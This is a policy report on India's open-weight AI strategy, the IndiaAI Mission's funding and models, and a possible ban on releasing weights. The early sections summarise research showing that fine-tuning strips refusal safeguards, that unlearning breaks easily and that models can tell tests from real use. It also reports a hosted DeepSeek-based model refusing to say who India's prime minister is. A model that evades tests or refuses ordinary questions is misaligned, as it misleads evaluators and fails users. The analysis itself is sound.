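# India's open-model strategy, its 2026 AI Impact Summit, and its likely response to bans on releasing model weights

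## Open weights, release prohibitions and India's AI programme

India's government funds the development of artificial intelligence (AI) models at home, lets anyone download many of them, and argues abroad that countries should share the technology. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in that series of intergovernmental meetings to take place in the Global South. Some people who work on AI safety want an international ban on publishing the most capable models, which would conflict with India's policy. Whether India could accept such a ban depends a good deal on which models it covers and who decides that.

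### What weights are, and what a holder can do with them

A finished model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The software that runs the model is ordinary by comparison, and most of the value is in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file costs almost nothing.

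Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines without sending data to the company that built it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples, such as court documents or text in a language the original developer neglected.

Fine-tuning also removes safeguards. A developer normally teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests in a late round of training. The refusals are stored in the weights like everything else the model learns, so further training can erase them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough. An attacker doesn't need to collect these examples, because the intact model will produce them when prompted. "Unlearning" methods, which are meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, are not much more robust. Researchers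 have broken leading versions by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident.

A company that keeps its weights private can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts, and fix a flaw for every user at once. It can do none of this for copies that other people run. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's page, which stops casual users. But private copies survive and their owners can upload them elsewhere, so a developer can't reverse a release the way it can reverse a decision to withhold weights.

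Tse and colleagues do identify one limit on the danger. The largest models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mainly from well-funded groups. This limit is weaker than it seems, because such a group can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, although anyone else would still need the hardware to run it or a host willing to do so.

### Open weights, open source and the possible rules

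An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. An open-source model also comes with enough of its code, and enough information about its training data, for an outsider to study, change and rebuild it. Most models that companies advertise as open source are only open-weight. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and no training code. Indian officials often say "open source" when they mean open-weight, so it is unclear from their praise of open source how much they want developers to publish. The distinction hardly matters for a ban on releasing weights, because a developer that published its weights would break the ban even if it withheld its data and code.

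A release prohibition bars developers from publishing a model's weights, usually if the model exceeds a threshold, such as an amount of training compute or a dangerous capability. The developer can still build the model and sell access to it. A limit on training applies earlier and is stricter, because it prevents the model from being built.

Under staged access, a developer first lets selected users try a model through a service it controls while withholding the weights, which it may publish later. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way: it had vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

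Training limits, release prohibitions and staged access affect a user in Bengaluru very differently. Under a training limit, nobody has the model. Under a release prohibition, the user can rent access to it for as long as the developer and the developer's government allow. Under staged access, the user has to wait but may eventually get a copy of the weights.

Z.AI also helped write the framework in which that example appears, together with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and a developer whose model falls in the red zone suspends the release pending re-evaluation. Z.AI's agreement to a red zone has some significance because the company publishes weights itself. But the framework is voluntary and leaves the release decision with the developer. An international prohibition would make suspension compulsory,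 and to have much effect it would also have to give the decision to someone else.

### The case for a prohibition and the case against it

The case for a ban begins with the fact that a company that has misjudged a model's danger can still correct the mistake if the model is hosted, but not once the weights are published. Testing before release is a poor substitute, because frontier models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and because the tester has to estimate what a skilled team could later get from the weights by fine-tuning them. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Each release may also add only a little risk, but many releases together can add a lot. A developer that judges its releases one at a time will miss this, while one that follows a limit set in advance might not. Supporters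 of a ban want it to be international because one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model, and weights published in one country can in practice be downloaded anywhere.

Opponents answer that a ban would do the most harm to those who cannot afford to train a leading model. Without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and some research on how models work internally also needs the weights. Hospitals and ministries could no longer run the best models on their own premises, and the people who defend computer networks would depend on a handful of suppliers. *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Mittal, 2026) reports that speakers at the New Delhi summit complained that "AI empires" decide who may examine frontier models,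 and so who gets to advise governments about them. Forbidding a model's release also adds very little safety if other tools already offer the same capabilities cheaply.

Part of this dispute turns on unsettled facts, chiefly marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Most current evaluations do not measure it systematically. It is also unclear whether safeguards can keep working once a model's weights are published. Filtering harmful material out of the training data looks most promising. In one result cited in the international report, it prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, but a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool. If such methods improve, a prohibition could be narrower. The objection about power would remain, and it may matter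 more than the technical one to a government in India's position. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* rejects the choice between open and closed, but accepts that nobody can contain a model after its release.

### The IndiaAI Mission

India's main public AI programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million) over five years. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it through a division called IndiaAI. The Cabinet's announcement, PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, describes seven components. Financial Express (2026), an Indian business newspaper, lists the funding for each.

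| Component | What it is for | Outlay (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Shared access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run models | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre, also called Foundation Models | Indian models, both general and for particular sectors | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Capital for AI companies | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
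| FutureSkills | University courses, data and AI labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | Uses of AI that ministries and states ask for | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | A single source of non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and governance frameworks | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The safety component is tiny. That is weak evidence about India's view of a ban, since writing rules costs far less than buying computing time, but it does show the programme's purpose. The announcement promises "tech sovereignty", global competitiveness and technology "for social good", but does not commit the Mission to publishing the weights of the models it pays for. Openness developed in practice, notably through AIKosh, the government's online repository, which held more than 14,000 datasets and 331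 models by July 2026.

The Mission has spent its money slowly. Financial Express found in MeitY's budget documents that it spent ₹19.25 crore in 2024–25. The government then budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to ₹800 crore, and allocated ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. If the Mission spends the ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore in full, it will have used about 18% of its outlay in three of its five years. It has gained GPUs faster than it has spent money, because private companies supply the chips and the government subsidises their use. By June 2026 it had more than 45,000 GPUs, compared with an original target of 10,000. Financial Express also cites a report that nearly 80% of them are unused. By August the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian models, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

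### Why a ban would need India

India is the world's most populous country, with more than 1.4 billion people, and an unusual number of them write software. *India's developer community surges to 27 million on GitHub* (IANS, 2026) reports that GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, had 27 million developers in India in April 2026. Only the United States contributes more to open-source projects. Lokmat Times (2026), carrying the same agency's story, adds that Indian developers have made over 7.5 million contributions to open-source AI projects. These are GitHub's own figures about its users, most of whom have surely never worked with a model's weights. They still suggest how many people in India could use a published model, or object to losing access to one. A survey by the Competition Commission of India, which Mittal cites, found that 76% of Indian startups build their applications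 on open-source technologies, which also include much more than models.

India's diplomatic standing also matters, because a prohibition agreed among a few rich countries would look to many others like protection for those countries' companies. India's signing would do more than most countries' to counter that impression. Mittal, an analyst at the research institute Carnegie India, wants India to convene the Global South on this subject, using openness to spread AI's benefits. This is a recommendation to the Indian government, not evidence that other developing countries would follow. The summit is better evidence that they might, since 88 countries and international organisations adopted its declaration.

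India also depends on other countries for AI. GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a MeitY page, and India buys them through the global market. American companies dominate the cloud services that Indian firms use to run AI. The most advanced models are foreign too, and the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser warns in a white paper that relying on them limits India's ability to ensure transparency and alignment with national priorities.

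S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, told reporters in October 2026 that proprietary models carry a risk of data transfer and may learn "at the cost of our data", according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. The newspaper describes India as turning to open-source and open-weight models, which it can run without sending data abroad. India's treatment of the Chinese company DeepSeek follows the same logic. Mittal writes that the government restricted DeepSeek's own hosted service mainly because it stored data on Chinese servers, while policymakers privately treated the published model as a technical asset.

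India's dependence on foreign suppliers makes downloadable weights valuable as insurance, since a copy on an Indian server keeps working after a supplier withdraws its service. It also lets the countries that control the supply of chips press India to accept a ban it dislikes.

### Four questions for each case

India's likely response to bans on releasing model weights has to be inferred from what it has funded, ruled, signed and said on related issues. Ministers' speeches, the government's actions and analysts' interpretations of both are different kinds of evidence, and they sometimes conflict.

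1. **Did India favour access to weights?** "Access to AI" can mean a cheap subscription to somebody else's service. Support for that is compatible with a release prohibition, whereas support for downloadable models is not, at least above the threshold.
2. **Did it accept any limit on release?** A government can praise openness in general and still allow exceptions for dangerous models.
3. **Was the commitment binding?** Signing a voluntary declaration costs little, and so does ignoring it later.
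4. **Who would decide?** Somebody has to determine that a model has crossed the line, whether the developer, MeitY, a foreign government or an international body. India might accept a limit that its own ministry applied and refuse the identical limit in the hands of another state.

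## Indian models built on foreign open weights

Few Indian companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. Several of the best-known Indian models instead started from base models that developers in France, the United States or China had already trained. In each case the Indian developer changed the model's weights, which a subscription to a foreign chatbot would not have allowed.

### Sarvam-M

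Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, published Sarvam-M on 23 May 2025, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025). The M stands for Mistral, the French company that made the base model, Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral released that model, which has 24 billion parameters (weights), under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone alter a model and sell the result. Sarvam AI's technical post, *Sarvam-M*, explains what the company changed and why. For example, the base model lacked a basic understanding of whole numbers and arithmetic in Hindi.

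Sarvam started with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a model's weights to make good answers to example prompts more likely. Its engineers gathered 11.5 million prompts from public datasets and cut them to about 3.7 million, removing duplicates and favouring the harder and better-written ones. They used roughly a third of these to produce answers in ten Indian languages, with Hindi taking the largest share. Some of this text was in native script, and the rest was in Latin letters or mixed with English, as many Indians type.

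The engineers also took many of their training answers from another model. They compared three open-weight models and found that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, wrote the best formal text in all ten languages. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model is called distillation, and it can also pass on the teacher's political bias. In one of Sarvam's examples, the answer to a question about redrawing electoral districts in the United States stated China's commitment to non-interference. A filter flagged about 0.5% of the examples for political or similar bias. The engineers replaced those answers, in some cases using a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had modified to remove such bias.

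Sarvam then used reinforcement learning, in which the developer supplies no example answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Sarvam chose problems that the model already solved about 20% of the time. Easier problems reduced the gains by up to 6%, while harder ones made training slower. Code earned partial credit for the share of tests it passed, and a bonus for passing them all.

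Sarvam reports average gains over the base model of 20% on Indian-language tests, 21.6% in mathematics and 17.6% in programming. These gains are relative, and the individual scores, which range from 0 to 1, vary a lot.

| Test | Mistral Small | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| General knowledge in Indian scripts (MMLU-IN) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics in English (GSM-8K) | 0.92 | 0.94 |
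| School mathematics in Indian scripts | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| School mathematics in Indian languages, Latin letters | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Harder programming tasks (LiveCodeBench) | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Sarvam-M improved most where its base model was weakest. But Sarvam ran these tests itself and used its own translation models to make the Indian-language versions of several of them. It also tested Sarvam-M in a mode that reasons before answering, which the base did not have, so part of the gain in mathematics and code probably comes from the extra reasoning.

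Opinions differ on whether this counts as an Indian achievement. Sarvam presented the model as a step towards "a Sovereign AI Ecosystem in India", and it has a reasonable case, because its engineers gave the model abilities that Mistral had not, and Sarvam-M beat Meta's Llama 3.3, which is almost three times its size, on most of the Indian-language tests. But Mistral did the most expensive part of the training, and almost all of the model's English-language knowledge comes from Mistral's work. Sarvam also used other foreign open-weight models to prepare its data. It sorted and graded the data with Llama, picked out the English prompts with Google's Gemma, and grouped similar prompts with a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. "An Indian adaptation of a French model" seems the fairest description. The *sarvam-m* entry on AIKosh, the government's own repository, likewise describes the model as "built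 on Mistral-Small".

Sarvam's failed experiments are the best evidence that adapting foreign models has limits. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of tokens designed mainly for European languages tends to split Indian words into many small pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. Sarvam tried adding Indian-language tokens to Mistral's vocabulary, but the model lost a significant part of its knowledge, and extensive fine-tuning did not restore it. The company concluded that it needed to train models from scratch with a more suitable vocabulary. It later did so with its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models, and it now tells users of Sarvam-M to move to the larger one.

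A developer that can't change a base model's vocabulary can choose a base model with a better one. Sarvam built Sarvam-Translate, which covers all 22 of India's officially recognised languages, on Google's Gemma 3 because that model split Indian languages into fewer tokens than other open models did, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. Developers have this choice only while several foreign developers publish competing weights.

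### Fathom-R1-14B

Fractal, an Indian analytics and AI company, showed in 2025 that improving another developer's model can cost very little. Fractal AI Research's *Fathom-R1-14B* describes a mathematical reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and a post-training cost of $499. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its initial training, including the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that Sarvam used.

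Two Chinese companies had already done most of the work behind Fractal's model. Alibaba trained the original model, Qwen2.5-14B. DeepSeek then fine-tuned it on 800,000 samples written by its much larger R1, according to SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B*. This distillation was meant to give the smaller model some of R1's reasoning ability. DeepSeek published the distilled model, and Fractal started from it.

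Fractal fine-tuned two separate copies. It trained one on about 5,000 problems arranged from easier to harder, and the other on about 9,500 hard problems, each paired with the shortest reasoning that solved it. It then merged the two copies' weights. The first run took 48 hours of computing on an H100, an NVIDIA AI chip, and cost $136 at Fractal's prices. The second took 128 hours and cost $363.

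The finished model answered 52.7% of questions correctly in a single attempt on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 45.5% for the base model. On a Harvard–MIT competition, it scored 35.3%, up from 30.0% for the base. It also gained about five points on a test of graduate-level science, although Fractal had trained it only on mathematics. The base could already do most of what Fathom can do. The $499 paid for a real but modest improvement, and that figure excludes what Alibaba and DeepSeek had already spent on the base.

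Fractal also advertised reasoning at the level of o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its model matches o4-mini's lowest setting when each gives its most common answer from 64 attempts, with both scoring 76.7% on the AIME. In a single attempt, o4-mini scores higher, at 60.2%.

Fractal published Fathom's weights, training data and recipes under the permissive MIT licence, so others could repeat and extend its work. That makes Fathom more open than most models that companies call open source. Fractal also meant the release to advertise its larger proposal to the IndiaAI Mission. SiliconIndia's *Fractal Launches Fathom-R1-14B Reasoning Model on DeepSeek for $499* reports that the company had proposed three reasoning models, the biggest with 70 billion parameters.

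### Varya

Sarvam and Fractal chose their foreign base models as private companies. The Indian government also supported building on foreign open weights when it backed Varya, a model that generates short videos. The Bengaluru company Avataar AI built Varya by distilling Wan 2.2, an open-weight video model from Alibaba. The IndiaAI Mission supported the work and launched the model on 12 June 2026.

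A video model of this kind starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a clip appears, and every step takes computing time. Distillation has a slightly different meaning here, in that a student model learns to produce a result like its teacher's in fewer, larger steps. Wan 2.2 needs 50 steps and Varya needs four, according to The Next Web's *India's Avataar AI launches a video model that costs $0.005 per second*. Avataar didn't need to invent the method. Carnegie Mellon University's *Accelerating Video Generation through Distillation* (2025) describes a project that made the same reduction with the earlier Wan 2.1 and kept most of the visual quality.

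Most of Varya's saving probably comes from running fewer steps rather than from using a smaller network. Outlook Business reports that Varya has 14 billion parameters. Wan 2.2 has 27 billion but uses only 14 billion at each step, according to Cliprise, a vendor of video tools. The size of the saving depends on the comparison. The Next Web reports that Varya is 27 times cheaper than its rivals, while Outlook Business says it is nearly 20 times cheaper than many of them. Avataar also designed the model to recognise Indian festivals, food and clothing, which foreign video models often get wrong.

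Indian officials presented Varya as a national product. S. Krishnan of MeitY described the launch as part of a commitment to release "homegrown sovereign AI models", according to The Free Press Journal's *India Launches Varya AI Video Model*, which also notes that Varya was not built from scratch. The state broadcaster's News On AIR called the model "indigenous" in its headline, *Video Story Generating Indigenous AI Model Varya launched* (2026). Officials evidently use these words for a model that an Indian company has adapted and controls, whatever its origin. This usage is generous to Avataar, but by counting an altered Alibaba model as sovereign, the government has accepted foreign weights, including Chinese ones, as a legitimate basis for its own programme.

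The Mission also intended to share the model, and LatestLY's *Varya* reported at the launch that it would be available with open weights on AIKosh. Avataar could offer this only because Alibaba had released Wan 2.2 under Apache 2.0. Alibaba chose differently for the more capable Wan 2.6, which Cliprise describes as a commercial service. Indian developers can therefore lose access to better weights even if no government bans their release, because a foreign company can stop releasing them.

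### DeepSeek on Indian servers

In January 2025, DeepSeek offered R1 both as a chatbot on its own servers and as weights anyone could download. The Indian government treated the two very differently within two days.

On 29 January the finance ministry's Department of Expenditure advised against using AI tools on office computers and devices, warning that apps "such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek etc" endangered the confidentiality of government data and documents (Rediff, 2025). The next day Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said that India would soon host DeepSeek on its own servers "the way we have hosted Llama" (News Arena India, *Indian servers to host DeepSeek AI to ensure data privacy*, 2025). His officials had already worked out how many servers they would need, according to Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek*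 (2025).

The two decisions are consistent. Oneindia's *IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw On China's DeepSeek* notes that DeepSeek's privacy policy provides for storing its chatbot users' data in China. Data typed into a copy of the model on an Indian server can stay in the country, and Vaishnaw gave this as the reason for the plan. The ministry expressed the same worry about data in its note and named an American service alongside the Chinese one, so hostility to China can't be the whole explanation.

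The restriction was also narrower than later summaries suggest. It covered the finance ministry's staff and their office devices. Reuters could not immediately confirm whether other ministries had issued similar advisories, according to its report in The News International, *India's finance ministry advises staff against using ChatGPT, DeepSeek*. Mittal describes a government restriction on DeepSeek's hosted service, but an advisory to civil servants falls well short of a ban on public use. India had already shown it could impose such a ban by blocking more than 300 Chinese apps over national security concerns.

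Vaishnaw's one condition for hosting DeepSeek was that it first go through security checks, according to Patel (2025), in *Hosting DeepSeek in India will address data privacy concerns, minister says*. Indian officials would do the checking, and the condition restricted what Indian servers would run, not what DeepSeek could publish. Vaishnaw was endorsing downloadable weights, not just access to a foreign service. CDO Magazine's *India to Host DeepSeek on Local Servers Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports that he wanted India eventually to host all open-source models.

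It is unclear whether the government ever hosted DeepSeek itself. Indian companies did so within weeks, but local hosting did not always remove the model's pro-China answers. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tested two of the companies' versions against unaltered DeepSeek models on third-party servers, asking each question twice. Yotta Data Services had advertised its chatbot, myShakti, as India's first "sovereign" one, but the chatbot ran a small DeepSeek model, apparently without retraining. It praised China's human rights record in Xinjiang and sometimes assigned Demchok, an area on the disputed Himalayan border, to China. Krutrim, the AI company of the ride-hailing group Ola, appeared to have adapted the full R1. Its version described the border as disputed and answered questions critical of China in detail, but refused to answer questions about India's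 prime minister, Narendra Modi, including who he is.

The test was small, and a filter around the model could explain some of Krutrim's refusals. Still, the results suggest that moving a model to an Indian server protects the user's data but doesn't change the views expressed in the model's answers. Changing those takes further work, and the operator needs control of the model to do it. The operator can use that control to make the model more accurate or more obedient, and Krutrim seems to have done some of both.

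DeepSeek also encouraged India to build its own models. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that MeitY called for proposals for Indian foundation models ten days after R1's release. Several Indian AI leaders said DeepSeek had inspired them by building a leading model for much less than its competitors spent.

### How many Indian firms rely on open models

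The figure Mittal cites, that 76% of startups build on open-source technologies, comes from the *Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, which the Competition Commission of India released in October 2025. The Management Development Institute, a business school in Gurgaon, surveyed AI startups for the study.

The figure is weaker evidence of dependence on open weights than it appears. The respondents were AI startups, about two-thirds of which mainly build applications, so the figure doesn't describe Indian startups in general. It also covers open-source technology other than models. Only 66% of respondents used generative AI, which includes chatbots and language models, so at least 10% must use open-source technology without using generative AI. The share building on open-weight language models can't be higher than 66%, and it could be much lower, because some of those respondents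 presumably rent closed models from companies such as OpenAI.

Others have repeated the figure without these qualifications. In February 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source software, announced a report with Meta saying that "76% of Indian startups use open source AI". This appears to be the Commission's figure, applied to all startups and to AI specifically. Meta publishes Llama, so it has an obvious interest in the broader claim.

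Neither version says whose models the startups use. The Commission names American companies as suppliers of open-source technology, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, but the individual models suggest a larger Chinese role. Fathom, Varya, myShakti and Krutrim's version of R1 were all built from Chinese weights, and Sarvam-M was trained using a Chinese teacher model. These few prominent cases can't establish market shares, and only Varya dates from 2026. But the developers seem to have chosen models mostly for technical reasons. Sarvam used Gemma for its vocabulary and R1 for the quality of its answers, while Fractal wanted a small model that could already reason. The supplier's nationality does not appear to have deterred any of these developers, and by June 2026 some people in India were openly calling for the country to adopt more Chinese models.

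## The models the IndiaAI Mission paid for, and what was released

The IndiaAI Mission gives Indian teams money and computing time to train their own models, which should make the country less dependent on what foreign companies choose to publish. Anyone can now download the best-known of these, Sarvam AI's 105-billion-parameter model. But the Mission's original terms did not require Sarvam to publish it, and the other developers the Mission funds have been less clear about what they are releasing.

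### The call for proposals

MeitY opened the competition on 30 January 2025. IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models* describes an invitation to startups, researchers and entrepreneurs to build models trained on Indian datasets, and reports 506 proposals over three rounds. Janmabhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper, printed the English text of the call. An expert panel judged each proposal on the team's record and on its technical plan, data, timetable and costs. Winners without a company had to form one within 30 days.

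Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who runs the Mission, told applicants they could build on existing open-source models if they convinced the experts, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. Varya, which Avataar adapted from an Alibaba model, fits that rule.

The government chose Sarvam first, in April 2025, and added Soket AI Labs, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai in May. In September it chose eight more, including Fractal, Tech Mahindra, Avataar, ZenteiQ and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* lists all eight with their plans. By August 2026 the total had risen from 12 teams to 20 proposals. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* classes 12 of the 20 as large multimodal models and eight as small language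 models.

IndiaAI first gives a team a grant, computing credits, or both, in instalments that depend on the team's progress. It may later invest more in return for shares, on terms both sides agree to. *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access* reports that the ministry considered taking 2–4% of each startup that received GPUs, and that investors worried about conflicts of interest.

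The government seems to have covered Sarvam's whole computing bill, though accounts of the subsidy differ. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*, citing unnamed sources, puts the subsidy at 100% for teams building foundation models and 40% for everyone else. TelecomLive's *Sarvam AI will open source its IndiaAI Mission AI models* gives Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore of a ₹246.71 crore bill, which is 40%. A later release from the government's Press Information Bureau, *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), puts Sarvam's financial and computing support at ₹246.72 crore, almost exactly the whole bill. The government seems to have recorded the standard 40% as a subsidy and the rest under another heading, possibly as payment for shares.

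### Whether funded developers have to publish

Under the call, the developer keeps the intellectual property in its model, and the government receives a perpetual licence to use the model for public purposes. The call does not require developers to publish weights, code or training data. Singh told applicants that they would sell their models, while the government kept "full autonomy" to use them for public good.

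This arrangement drew criticism as soon as the government chose Sarvam. The Morning Context's *Should Sarvam AI open-source its models after getting government support?* quotes a critic who asked why DeepSeek could publish a privately funded model when India wasn't asking the same of a publicly funded company. Paras Chopra, founder of software company Wingify, made a similar complaint, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Pratyush Kumar, one of Sarvam's founders, replied that the government was providing computing time in exchange for equity. That fairly answers the charge that taxpayers got nothing, but it doesn't explain why equity was a better return for the public than weights.

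Sarvam then changed, or at least clarified, its position. In mid-2025 Vivek Raghavan, its other founder, said the company would publish its Mission-funded models under permissive licences. Singh went further at an open-source event in Delhi, promising that all the language models the government sponsored would be openly available, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI*.

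The call left publication to the developer. Openness became official policy only later, at least partly in response to public pressure. Individual funding agreements may have made that policy binding, but Singh announced a general intention and cited no contractual term. "Openly available" could also describe a free service. BMZ Digital.Global's *Policy Brief on Open source AI in India* (2026) describes the Mission's aim as providing computing power, datasets and models as public infrastructure, which could also describe a free service.

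The perpetual licence lets the government run a model it has funded whether or not the public can download it, so ministries would keep their Indian models under a ban on releasing weights. Startups, universities and hospitals have no such licence and would lose the most.

### The supply of GPUs

By August 2026 the government had approved 15 companies to supply the Mission's GPUs. The official subsidised price is about ₹65 an hour, according to Financial Express. Sarvam's bill for 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs over six months works out at about ₹138 per GPU-hour before any subsidy and ₹83 after the standard one, so users cannot have paid ₹65 for every GPU.

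The pool grew quickly at first. NeGD (2025), the government's digital agency, announced that 15,916 GPUs would be added to the existing 18,417, for a total of 34,333. By September 2025 the total was 38,000 and the target for the end of the year was 50,000, but in December the total was still about 38,000. It passed 45,000 in June 2026. Earlier that year, Singh said it could reach 100,000 by December.

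These totals count chips that suppliers have agreed to provide, which may not yet be running. Inc42 noted that the additional GPUs announced in 2025 had not gone live. In September 2025, Entrepreneur India reported that only Sarvam and Gnani had received subsidised access. BharatGen's team also acknowledged supply delays, according to Convergence Now's *IndiaAI Names 8 Partners to Build Foundation AI Models*.

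It is hard to tell whether India has too few GPUs or too many. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that nearly 80% are unused. According to Financial Express, Rhodium's explanation is that few Indian startups train models, and most build applications on foreign cloud services instead. The government's figures also suggest low use. By August 2026 it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, which would occupy 45,000 chips for less than nine days. But that total evidently leaves out the largest training runs, because Sarvam's cluster alone could have used about 18 million hours in six months.

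In *From Proposals to Products*, a review published by the Indian research institute IMPRI, Sachdeva argues that demand already exceeds supply. She notes that 43 of the 506 proposals were for large language models that would each need at least 2,000 GPUs, or at least 86,000 in total. But a request for free chips is weak evidence of what a company would pay for. Both accounts could be partly right, because a large training run needs thousands of similar chips connected to one another. Fifteen suppliers might together have many idle GPUs but few clusters of that size.

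### Who received the money

By mid-2026 the Mission had committed ₹2,194.29 crore in GPUs and cash to 12 teams, according to Mint. That is more than the ₹1,971 crore budget for Foundation Models, so some of it presumably comes from the Mission's compute budget. It is also more than the whole Mission's spending in 2024–25 plus its budgets for the next two years, which total roughly ₹1,819 crore after the cut to the 2025–26 budget. This suggests that much of the support had not yet been delivered.

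BharatGen, a non-profit consortium of nine institutions, has almost half of the total. Entrepreneur India reported its award in September 2025 as ₹988.6 crore, and Mint reported it as ₹1,058.82 crore. Most likely, the smaller figure covers only computing time and the larger one includes cash for other costs. Sachdeva calls the smaller figure a compute subsidy and describes awards as computing costs plus a separate allocation for expenses such as datasets and staff. Inc42 reports that Soket also applied for both GPUs and cash, asking for ₹14.5 crore in cash. None of these sources breaks down BharatGen's award, so this explanation is an inference.

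Other teams received far less than BharatGen. Entrepreneur India reports that Fractal received ₹34.58 crore and Tech Mahindra ₹1.06 crore, so BharatGen's grant was roughly a thousand times Tech Mahindra's.

### What the teams released

The table covers the main models that Mission-funded teams had launched by November 2026, except Varya. Most are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so cost less to run than their total size suggests. The table draws on CiOL (an Indian technology publication), Rediff, Mint, Sachdeva and Financial Express.

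| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Training | Licence or stated terms | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam AI | 32 billion, mixture-of-experts | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | Weights, on AIKosh and Hugging Face |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam AI | 106 billion, mixture-of-experts | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | Weights, on AIKosh and Hugging Face |
| Param2 17B | BharatGen | 17 billion, mixture-of-experts | From scratch | Expected to be open-source | A model, on terms Mint does not describe |
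| Vachana | Gnani.ai | The team had promised 14 billion | Speech in Indian languages | A commercial voice product | A text-to-speech system, with no reported release of weights |
| EKA-1 | Soket | 26.3 billion, "sparse hybrid" | About 7.5 trillion tokens | "Open", with no licence named at launch | A model, to be accessible through AIKosh |
| Dhir 2B and 5B | ZenteiQ | 2 billion and 5 billion, mixture-of-experts | From scratch, on Google's AI chips | "Open-source", with no licence named at launch | Two models, to be accessible through AIKosh |

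Only Sarvam's models come with both downloadable weights and a licence that clearly lets others alter and sell them. The Mission launched EKA-1 and the Dhir models together in November 2026. Their developers emphasised that customers, such as banks or defence organisations, could run them offline. Customers need the weights to do that, but a company can supply them under a private contract without publishing them. S. Krishnan of MeitY said that platforms such as AIKosh can make the models accessible to researchers, students and the wider public. That would be a public release if anyone can download the models.

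Several teams have so far built much less than they proposed. Soket said it would develop an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, more than four times the size of EKA-1. BharatGen plans to go up to one trillion parameters, and its founding director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, told Mint that the next step is 70 to 100 billion. Sarvam came closest to its original plan, which *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* describes as an open-source model with 120 billion parameters.

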